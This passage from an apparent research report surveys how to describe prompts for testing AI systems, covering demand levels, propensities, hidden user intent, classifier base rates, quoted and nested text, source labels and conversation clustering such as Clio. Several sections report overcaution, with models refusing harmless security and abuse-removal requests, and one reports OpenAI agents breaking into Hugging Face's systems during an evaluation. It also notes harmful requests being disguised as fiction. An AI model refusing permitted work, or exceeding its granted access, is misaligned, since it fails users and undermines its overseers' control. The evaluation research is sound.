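Rating one item's demand levels takes 16 calls to GPT-4o, which is a lot to do before answering a user, so Bean and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the ratings. It rated all 28,659 items in under 20 minutes, or more than 20 per second. A live system could probably estimate demand levels quickly enough to act on them, but it could not do the same for working time as METR measures it. The network was trained on ordinary prompts and also tried on benchmark items, but how well it would rate a long conversation with three attachments is uncertain.

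### Success is not safety

A more basic limitation is that demand levels predict whether a model will answer correctly, not how much harm its answer could do. The two paracetamol questions, about people who weigh 70 and 7 kilos, would probably get similar ratings. That may be right for predicting success, because neither is much harder than the other. But a mistake about the infant is far more likely to kill someone, and none of the scales measure that. For some requests, such as the poisoner's chemistry question, the harm would come from a correct answer.

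Zhou and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and encourage others to add scales for safety. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of Zhou's secondary co-authors, singles out propensities as a promising extension. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks, rather than an ability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have since built the extension. Their starting point is that more ability is always better, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose that a model can have $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model picks the third, and a very cautious one picks the first. Each item therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit l to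 an upper limit u, and the chance of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's propensity, a controls how sharp the edges of the band are, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle. At either edge, the chance is about one half. If u is infinite, no propensity is too high, and the formula becomes the usual curve for an ability.

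The team wrote rubrics for four propensities, with levels from −3 to +3: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. It then gave twelve models easy multiple-choice questions, along with standing instructions that pushed them to different levels. The measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely. This is encouraging for the measurement, but it also means that a propensity depends on both the model and its instructions. A company that builds a product on the model can change a propensity by adding a sentence to the instructions, so the developer's earlier profile may no longer apply.

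Propensities improved predictions only a little. On six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, adding three of the four propensities to the demand levels raised the AUROC by 0.019 for unfamiliar benchmarks and by 0.0015 for familiar ones. The second gain could easily be chance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents and long tasks, which they have not yet tested.

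Of the four, answering beyond what the model knows is the closest to a safety property, since a model that guesses at a drug dose is dangerous even if it usually guesses well. None of the four concerns whether a model will help with a harmful request. Anyone writing test items for a scale that did would first have to decide which response counts as a success, and for many requests that depends on why the user is asking.

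## Can the user's intent be one of the dimensions?

"Intent" can mean a user's task or their purpose. The task is what they want the model to do, such as translate a letter or explain a chemical reaction. The purpose is what they will use the result for. The ten intents in the grid of 200,000 cells, such as learning a fact or drafting a text, were tasks, which are usually clear from the prompt. But the student and the poisoner who ask the same chemistry question differ only in purpose. This hidden purpose, or latent intent, affects how harmful an answer is, but nobody can infer it with certainty from the text.

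### Sorting requests by task

People were sorting requests by task long before chatbots. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, credit Broder with an early division of web searches into informational, navigational (reaching a particular site) and transactional. Their taxonomy, built from 1,193 chatbot conversations, has 57 request types in six broad modes. In a final check on 294 new conversations, all 1,247 user messages fitted the taxonomy, but only one author labelled them, and the team did not calculate agreement between annotators while building the taxonomy. They classify only the observable action, because the same action can have different motives.

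Other lists are shorter. A summary by the United Nations University describes a split of ChatGPT messages into asking (49 per cent), doing (40) and expressing (11). *Search Arena* (2025) has nine categories and *WildSEEK* (2026) has five. The lists also classify the same task differently. Translation is "text processing" in *Search Arena*, "content creation" in *WildSEEK*, and a separate category in the AI Observatory taxonomy, which *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applies to three collections of conversations. In those collections, 57 to 80 per cent of conversations included content generation and 34 to 58 per cent included information retrieval, so many conversations contained both. A grid would therefore have to label single messages, and even a single message can contain two tasks.

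Annotators usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of items and chance would give 20 per cent, kappa is 0.75.

The table compares *Search Arena* with three other papers. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), annotators extracted the task and its details from each query. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) covers requests for advice, and *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers undergraduates.

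| Source | What annotators labelled | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Arena* | Main task, from nine | 0.65 | – |
| *Search Arena* | Task, counting the top two choices | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* | Task and details | about 0.87 | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* | Kind of student interaction | – | 0.83 |
| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | Topic, from 7 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
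| *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* | Topic, from 25 | 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.57 |

Task therefore looks about as workable a dimension as topic, at least with a short list of tasks and some tolerance for second choices. It deserves a better rating than intent as a whole. But none of these annotators had to say what the user would do with the answer.

### The same sentence from two people

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 45 neutral queries with a benign and a malicious motive. One query is a request for classic jokes. The sender might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone who wants to rework the jokes into insults.

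A program that reads only the text must give both senders the same label, because they sent the same text. At best, it can estimate P(malicious | x), the share of people sending text x who mean harm. If 3 in every 1,000 of them do, an ideal classifier would output 0.003 for every sender. An operator could add up these probabilities over a month to estimate how many malicious requests arrived, but would have to know which requests were malicious to keep the model out of the malicious cell.

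A purpose attribute would also create pairs of cells with identical contents. Testers could file the joke request under both "humorist" and "insults", but the model would receive the same text each time, so it could not systematically answer the two senders differently. The attribute is more useful for limiting what a safety claim covers. A developer can exclude criminal use from the claim, and a court may establish the user's purpose afterward.

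A user's purpose is hard to guess even when the user isn't hiding it. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with models about tasks of their own choosing and privately note their reasons for sending messages. One person's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but the note showed that the person was an anxious, inexperienced traveller. Three frontier models read each conversation up to a given message and guessed the reason for it. Another model scored how well the guesses matched the notes on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 2.93, just under "partial overlap". The exact number depends on which model does the scoring, and only 37 per cent of the notes were mainly about a goal or motive. Still, these were volunteers with everyday tasks, and the purpose of someone planning a crime is probably harder to guess because that person has a reason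 to mislead.

One result seems to suggest otherwise. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of the same task. A dual-use prompt has both plausible benign uses and plausible malicious ones. Four annotators accepted all the benign and malicious labels and 97.8 per cent of the dual-use ones. But the team had generated each prompt to fit its label and discarded sets that kept failing a check. Accepting a dual-use label also means agreeing that you cannot tell what the prompt is for.

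### One malicious request in 10,000

Malicious requests are also rare, so even a very good classifier is unreliable when it flags a request. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious. A classifier flags 99 per cent of malicious requests (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of the rest (its specificity).

A million requests would include 100 malicious ones, and the classifier would catch 99. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 honest requests. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests, about 1 per cent, would be malicious. In general, with base rate π, sensitivity s and specificity c,

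P(malicious | flagged) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

An operator who refused every flagged request would refuse 101 honest requests for each malicious one. The specificity would have to be about 99.99 per cent for half the flags to be correct.

A flag raises the probability of malice nearly a hundredfold, which may justify a closer look but not a refusal. The share of flags that are right also depends on where the operator applies the classifier. If 1 in 100 requests about some toxin were malicious, half the flags on that subject would be right. However, 99 per cent is a generous assumption, because no classifier that reads only the text can separate honest and malicious people who send the same words. *FalseReject* (2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as a significant reason models refuse harmless requests.

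### When users state their purpose

Users can say what a request is for, though the model usually can't verify this. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on software-security work at three stages: explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit that uses it in an attack. On 50 of the tasks, the team also gave five models a sentence of context, such as that the user was working on a lab assignment.

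With the lab assignment, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8 per cent of the risky requests, down from 54.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, helping with 37.0 per cent of the safe requests, down from 53.4 per cent, while still refusing every risky one. The other three models hardly changed, but for two of them this is no sign of good judgment, because in the full benchmark GPT-6.1 Sol had refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had refused almost nothing.

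Testers could still use the user's stated purpose as an attribute, because it is in the text. This would usefully show how models respond to claims about purpose, but true and false claims would fall in the same cell. Framing a request as fiction would make even the stated purpose harder to identify.

### Hidden variables on the road

Drivers cannot see other drivers' plans, and they seldom know the friction of the road ahead, yet engineers parameterize driving anyway. They can do so because they can limit the damage from not knowing. Ignoring reaction time, the distance a car needs to stop is

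d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 mph, that is about 23 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and 163 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). A vehicle that is unsure of the surface can slow down and leave a longer gap. The car in front may brake without warning, but only as hard as physics allows, so a long enough gap covers that too.

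This suggests that an attribute list need not include everything that matters. It can omit a variable if some response is safe for all the variable's values and has acceptable drawbacks. In language, that response is often a refusal, which can have serious drawbacks. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested treated every request as dangerous, refusing even the 157 proof-of-concept requests that experts had rated as lower-risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with its defence, and it switched to open-weight models.

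The comparison also breaks down over deception. A malicious user can copy an honest user's wording, and road friction has no counterpart to that.

### Evidence from outside the message

An operator often has more evidence than the latest message, and it can help a great deal. If a second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 98 malicious and 100 honest requests per million would fail both, so nearly half of the requests that failed both would be malicious. Independence is hard to achieve, because someone with a cover story can keep it up for a whole conversation. The models in *ThoughtTrace* already had the conversation history, and their guesses were still mediocre. The revealing message may also come after the operator has answered, which puts the operator in the same position as the annotators in *WildSEEK*, who can consider earlier messages but not later ones.

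An agent can sometimes learn things from account data that it can't learn from the conversation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents that work inside companies. One of its studies keeps the request fixed and changes the records of what the user is allowed to do, which changes the right action. For example, a request to open a colleague's salary file might be routine from a payroll clerk but improper from anyone else.

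Permission would be a good attribute for such agents, since the operator can look it up before the agent acts. But this only works if the records are available. The same study also withholds the records that would decide the case, and a free account with only an email address gives the operator very little to look up. Even complete records don't show the user's purpose, since the payroll clerk may have permission and still be planning blackmail.

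### Judging the answer instead

A developer can also judge a request by how much harm the answer would enable, rather than trying to infer the user's purpose. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of inferring intent with two prompts that request the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

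The newer training rewards each answer by

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earns nothing, while a safe partial answer with h = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.5. A refusal that suggests useful alternatives can also earn a reward. For requests related to wrongdoing, the safety test is whether the answer offers "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

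In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. GPT-5 also gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, although the two models differ in many other ways. The user's purpose still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give information it would otherwise provide. Yuan and colleagues also sort their results by apparent intent, though they concede these labels are subjective.

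Honest users lose some help too, since a licensed pyrotechnician does not get the details either. That loss may be small. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge responses while imagining an assigned motive, and general answers without actionable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings. However, the participants only imagined their motives, and people with real deadlines might be less patient.

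Harm is also difficult to judge, particularly when the purpose is unclear. Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' answers to dual-use prompts by type. Their automated grader rated 58 per cent of high-level answers on the original topic and 52 per cent of direct answers unsafe. It rated only 19 per cent unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task. The grader was least reliable on dual-use prompts. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points for these prompts and 0.21 for malicious ones.

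Testers can define a cell in advance by what a correct answer would enable, but not by the harm in the actual answer, which depends on what the model writes. Saebo and colleagues rate proofs of concept this way on a four-level scale, from showing that a flaw is reachable to directly achieving an unauthorised result. When they gave DeepSeek a level 4 proof of concept, it produced working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one. With a level 3 proof of concept, the number rose from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks.

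The levels on this scale are ordered and do not depend on who is asking, so the scale could replace purpose as an attribute for security work. Pairs of experts assigned the same level only 52.5 per cent of the time, but they agreed 82.4 per cent of the time on whether a request belonged in the upper or lower half. An operator would still need a program that could assign the level before the model answers. A similar scale for other subjects would put the request for classic jokes at the bottom even if the person sending it wanted them for insults.

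## What happens when a prompt contains quoted, nested or fictional text?

The attributes described so far treat a prompt as one text with one topic and one task, but many prompts contain several texts. A user might paste in an email that quotes an earlier email, which reports what somebody said in a meeting. The model receives all these words together, but they have different authors, and the user may not agree with any of them.

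### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Poison is dangerous" uses the word "poison" to talk about a substance, while "'Poison' has six letters" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. A program that only searches for the word would treat the two sentences alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) sets out several competing theories of how quotation works. On one view, which the logician W. V. Quine described, a whole quotation is a single sign, and the words inside it matter no more to the sentence than "cat" matters to "cattle". This explains why it isn't safe to swap synonyms inside a quotation. For example, it is true that "bachelor" has eight letters, but replacing the quoted word with "unmarried man" makes the claim false. Testers who reword prompts to see whether a model's answers stay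 the same have to watch for quotations, because a rewording that is harmless elsewhere can change the right answer there.

Donald Davidson objected that if each quotation were a new name people had to learn, it would be hard to explain how they understand quotations they have never seen before. He proposed that quotation marks point to the words between them. He also noticed that a sentence can use and mention the same words at once. "The doctor said the dose 'could kill a child'" repeats the doctor's exact words and passes on the warning. A scheme that labelled every phrase as either used or mentioned would have trouble labelling "could kill a child".

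Reported speech, such as "the doctor said the dose was dangerous", gives the content without promising the exact words. Fiction may not be marked at all. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, suggests reading many statements about a story as if they began with "in such-and-such fiction". Roughly, a statement is true in the story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact, so a novelist doesn't have to mention that the characters have lungs. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, adds that a storyteller normally purports to be telling the truth. A page of a novel can therefore have the same wording as a real confession, and a model that receives only that page may be unable to tell which it is.

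### One letter, described twice

Suppose a user asks a model to translate a letter into Spanish. In the letter, a reader complains to a publisher about a scene in a novel where a villain sends a shopkeeper a note: "Pay by Friday or your shop will burn." A tester might describe the prompt with a flat list:

- task: translation
- contains: a letter, part of a novel, a quotation, a threat

The tester could also draw it as a tree, in which each text sits inside the one above:

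- a request from the user to the model, for a translation
  - a letter from a reader to a publisher, complaining
    - a novel by an author, for the public
      - a note from a villain to a shopkeeper, threatening arson

Now suppose a different reader's letter quotes a tender line from the novel, praises it, and adds that the publisher must pay by Friday or its office will burn. The flat list for this prompt is identical, because it records that there is a threat but not who is making it to whom. In the tree, the threat has moved up from the villain's note to the letter itself, so real people may be in danger. The model might still translate the letter, since the user could be the publisher, but it should probably point out that the threat looks serious.

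Splitting "threat" into "fictional threat" and "real threat" could fix this case. But a letter can also quote a real threat in order to report it to the police, or describe a novel in which a character invents a threat that nobody sent. Each new label handles one arrangement, and people can always write another. Any fixed list with a fixed set of values has a finite number of cells, but texts can be nested inside each other without limit, so some cell must contain infinitely many different trees. Limits on prompt length make the number finite in practice, but not small enough to help.

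The problem already affects real data. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studies how moderation systems handle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Its data set has eight labels for the context in which a slur appears, including "quote", "counter speech" and "discussion of slur", and all three apply when someone quotes a slur to object to it.

### Forty billion cells

Another option is to keep the grid and apply it to each text separately. With one embedded text, the grid of 200,000 cells becomes a grid of 200,000², or 40 billion. The publisher's letter has four layers, which gives 200,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10²¹. In general, if each text has c cells and contains at most one other text, the number of possible descriptions with up to d embedded layers is

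N_d = c × (1 + N_{d−1}), with N_0 = c.

These totals are somewhat inflated, because not every attribute applies to every layer. For example, a villain's note has no tool access, and nobody is asking the model to carry out the villain's task. If testers describe embedded texts only by topic, language and intent, each embedded text has 10,000 cells, and a prompt with one embedded text has 2 billion combinations instead of 40 billion. That is still far too many to test, and a second attachment would multiply the number again. Testers can also rule out few combinations, because a court judgment can contain a recipe and a bug report can contain a love poem.

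Driving has a mild version of the problem. A camera might confuse mention with use by mistaking a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one. But engineers can treat painted cyclists as one more hazard, without having to account for further content nested inside the picture.

### Do models confuse use with mention?

The early evidence comes from counterspeech, in which people often repeat hateful or false statements to challenge them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of them, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of replies to hate speech and 23 per cent of replies to misinformation. When the team asked it to detect the harmful content, it labelled 8.9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 per cent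 of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. These errors were more than three times as common on texts where GPT-4 had also mistaken mention for use.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, against 9.8 per cent of the others. This may be because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. When Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction between using words and mentioning them, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, the share of replies to hate speech that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent. Its detection of real hate speech fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 per cent.

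The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on HateCheck, a set of short texts for finding faults in hate-speech detectors. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent, but one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still described the derogatory phrase as objectionable. The model had apparently recognised the quotation and applied a bad rule to it, so a more detailed description of the prompt would not have been enough to prevent the error.

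Better instructions may not always fix such rules. Chance and Chang gave models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of those models are old, and reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than counterspeech because the right reading often depends on who is speaking.

### Threats and instructions

Researchers also disagree about what a model should do with alarming text inside an ordinary task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) counts it as an error if a model refuses to rate the sentiment of a question about killing someone. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Chu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine harmless tasks, such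 as summarising, and counted it as a failure if the model carried on and produced harmful text. Translation led to harmful output for 51 per cent of passages on average, and even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often continued. Chu and colleagues point out that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public.

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of text inside the task. A threat depends on who makes it and to whom, so a threat in a novel usually threatens no one. Information doesn't depend on the speaker in this way, so a correct drug dose in a novel is still correct outside it. This is expected on Lewis's account, in which the world of a story differs from ours as little as the story allows. People sometimes exploit this by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as routine work on a text.

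Testers can largely ignore the layers when they rate information on the previous section's scale, which measures what a correct answer would enable, but for threats and insults they need to know where in the tree the words are. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small tree like this for requests to remove abuse from a text. It judges the instruction and the content separately, and abusive content alone does not justify a refusal. Refusing too readily causes a practical problem because some moderation systems translate posts before checking them. According to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), toxic posts never reach the detector if the translating model declines them.

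### Can developers limit the depth?

A developer could declare that its model is for prompts with at most one embedded text. Nesting depth is a convenient attribute in some ways because it is a whole number. Testers can increase it one level at a time and see where errors become more common, much as they would increase rain in a driving test.

But software can reliably count only layers that have formal boundaries, such as attachments. The sentence "my sister says her boss told her the doctor was lying" has two layers of reported speech and no quotation marks. Even if software could count every layer, depth would be a poor measure of difficulty. Three layers of polite email may be easier for a model than one sarcastic quotation. A limit of one layer also leaves the developer with 40 billion cells, or 2 billion with the shorter list.

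### Labelling each part by its source

The software that assembles a prompt usually knows which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and can label them with no extra effort. Source is therefore a good attribute for the same reason that tool access is. Source also matters for safety because it helps determine whether the model should obey an instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

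Models do not follow such labels consistently. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool and the model's saved notes. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the range was 23 to 63 per cent. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation did worse in the system message than as labelled text in a user message. This was true of every model, whether or not it reasoned before answering. A tester who recorded only the source of each instruction would miss much of what determined the outcome.

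Source labels also apply only to whole messages, so they cannot distinguish the letter, the novel and the villain's note in the translation example, which all come from the user. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested messages that each contained an editing request, a pasted text and a casual comment that the user typed underneath. They checked whether the comment ended up in the edited text. One model worked "I barely slept last night" into a technical question, which then began "After a sleepless night".

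All 20 models made this mistake. The table shows how often three of the strongest did so.

| What separated the comment from the pasted text | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | 19.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% |
| Blank line | 21.0% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Markers around the pasted text | 2.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Markers, plus an instruction to leave out anything outside them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

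Markers therefore work well, especially if the prompt also explains what they are for. Without markers, the result depended heavily on how the comment was worded. When the comment suited the pasted text, such as a code comment under code, the three models treated it as part of that text 56 to 65 per cent of the time. Training on markers may help further. *LLMON* (2026) presents a markup language for separating instructions from data, and models trained on it executed the marked instruction with more than 83 per cent accuracy.

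Putting the markers in the right places is still difficult. Panthi and colleagues note that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, marks pastes that are longer than 800 characters or contain at least two line breaks. This threshold would leave a third of their test messages unmarked. If someone writes the whole message elsewhere and pastes it in, the software receives a single paste with no record of where the user's own words begin.

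### Rules instead of a list

A grammar can describe nested text with a finite number of rules. Two are enough for a simple example:

- A text can be a plain sentence.
- A text can be a speaker's name, the word "wrote", and another text in quotation marks.

The second rule can apply to its own result, so the two rules produce infinitely many texts. Testers can set whatever limit they like on the layers of quotation. With two plain sentences, five speakers and up to three layers, there are 2 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 312 texts, and a tester could run them all.

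A grammar also lets testers measure coverage by counting which kinds of text they have placed directly inside which others, instead of counting trees. Ten kinds, such as letters, news reports and novels, give 100 pairs, however deep the nesting goes. That total is manageable, but this method assumes that a model which handles a threat in a novel and a novel in a letter will also handle a letter containing a novel that contains a threat. Testers would have to check that assumption with deeper examples.

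Even a very simple grammar, such as HateCheck's sentence templates, can make a model's inconsistencies easy to detect. Wang and Song filled the gap in 421 of these templates with each of seven groups of people, which gave 2,947 texts. Changing only the group changed the verdict of one model, Hy4 Preview, on 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates. The model was especially likely to miss hatred of women.

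Engineers who test automated vehicles also build scenarios from parts. ASAM's language OpenSCENARIO DSL lets them combine small scenarios in sequence or in parallel and use the result inside a larger one. A lane change might be part of an overtaking manoeuvre, which is part of a motorway journey. However deeply engineers nest these parts, a simulator can turn them into one timeline of positions and speeds, and the lane change is still a lane change. Nested text cannot be reduced to a timeline in this way, because the surrounding text can change what the words inside it do.

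A grammar is therefore more useful for writing tests than for monitoring a live model. Testers who generate a prompt from rules know its tree, but their tests cover only the kinds of nesting they thought of. An operator who receives a real prompt has to work out the tree from the words, and the models that Panthi and colleagues tested often missed a single boundary.

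## Can clusters found in data replace attributes chosen by hand?

People chose the attributes in every list so far by deciding what might matter, so each list leaves out whatever they did not think of. An operator with millions of real conversations could instead have software sort them into groups of similar texts, called clusters, and treat each cluster as a cell. People would then not have to define the categories in advance, for example by deciding whether music counts as entertainment.

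### Grouping six messages

Software needs numbers to measure similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for a toy example:

| | Message | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | How long do I boil an egg? | (1, 1) |
| B | How much salt goes in pasta water? | (2, 1) |
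| C | Can I freeze cooked rice? | (1, 2) |
| D | Why won't my code compile? | (8, 8) |
| E | How do I sort a list in Python? | (9, 8) |
| F | Write a program that scales a recipe. | (5, 5) |

The most common method, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. The software picks k starting centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until no text changes cluster. With k = 2 and starting centres at A and D, message F is 5.7 from A and 4.2 from D, so it joins the programming questions. The centres then move to (1.33, 1.33) and (7.33, 7), and no message changes cluster, so the process stops.

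If the software starts from D and E instead, it ends up grouping F with the cooking questions, and that result is stable too. Users usually try several starts and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance from messages to their centres. The total is 16 for the first result and 22 for the second, so they would keep the first.

A density-based method looks for crowded regions. A simple version links any two messages within a set distance of each other. With a distance limit of 2, it finds one cluster of cooking questions and one of programming questions, and leaves F unassigned. A limit of 4.5 adds F to the programming questions, and a limit of 5 puts all six messages in one cluster. HDBSCAN, a more elaborate density-based method, determines the number of clusters from the density of the data, as *TopiCLEAR* (2025) explains. It labels texts that fit no cluster −1, and *Holistic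 Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) uses this label to count the texts without a meaningful topic.

That label could help an operator tell when a prompt is outside the domain. Plain k-means has no equivalent, so it would assign a wedding speech that landed at (50, 8) to the same cluster as the programming questions.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system worked at launch.

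Clio starts by extracting facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer must be at most two sentences long and leave out names. In one conversation from WildChat, a public data set, the user asked which of several options "was NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England". The model summarised this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and their relationship with England.

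An embedding model then turns each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the results, sometimes into thousands of clusters. Anthropic does not publish how many clusters it uses, because that would help people work out how much coordinated misuse could go on without forming its own cluster.

To name a cluster, a second language model reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a name and a description that should fit the first set and not the second. The question about the colonists is in the cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics".

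The system next builds a hierarchy. It embeds each cluster's name and description, groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model merges duplicate categories across neighbourhoods, assigns every cluster to the best category, and renames the categories to match the clusters assigned to them. The system repeats this process until the top level is short enough to browse.

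Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, the software drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model that names the clusters also leaves out private details, and an auditing model removes any cluster that still reveals some. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These layers can still fail, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such tools. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

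### A test with known topics

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics, prompts and replies in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent of the 19,476 conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a second set, which covered subjects such as making illegal drugs, it put 84 per cent of conversations in the right category out of 18.

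These figures are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem, because the team supplied the correct broad categories and Clio only had to sort its clusters into them. When Clio also had to produce the categories, the team judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but many geopolitics questions ended up in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The artificial conversations were probably also easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each one to fit a single topic.

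### Newer versions and rivals

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool then groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the categories and the share of answers in each.

*Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much the presence of any one conversation can change the published result. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, keep the guarantee but don't use embeddings, which they consider lossy. In their system, a language model writes a summary and some keywords for each conversation, and software counts the keywords. A model proposes topics from the most common keywords, then assigns each summary to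 one topic or to none. The system repeats the process within each topic to find narrower topics.

CALLIOPE's groups matched the labels that came with the test data better than Urania's did, and its descriptions made it easier for a judge to tell which group a set of texts came from. The two systems did about equally well when the judge had to pick out the text that did not belong with the others. CALLIOPE costs more, at about $175 for a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

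Under the strictest privacy settings, there may be no keywords left, in which case the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list then no longer comes from the data and is much like one a person might write in advance.

### What people had not listed

Clusters are attractive mainly because they can reveal categories nobody thought to include. Anthropic staff used Clio to find a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together. An attribute of individual prompts could not have recorded this coordination, because it was visible only across accounts.

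The staff also used clusters to find faults in their safety classifiers. They grouped the conversations that the classifiers had flagged and looked for groups that another model rated as harmless. One group contained combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and another contained requests for help with CVs. A tester listing prompts that might wrongly trigger a safety filter could easily have missed both.

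Each cluster has a share of the traffic, so together the clusters give a rough operational profile, meaning the probability of each kind of input in actual use. The two testers with their cats and dogs needed such a profile. The shares depend on what the analyst samples. In some studies, Anthropic sampled conversations directly, and in others it sampled Claude's replies and then looked up the conversations they came from. With the second method, a conversation with 20 replies is about 20 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one.

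### Rare requests and new ones

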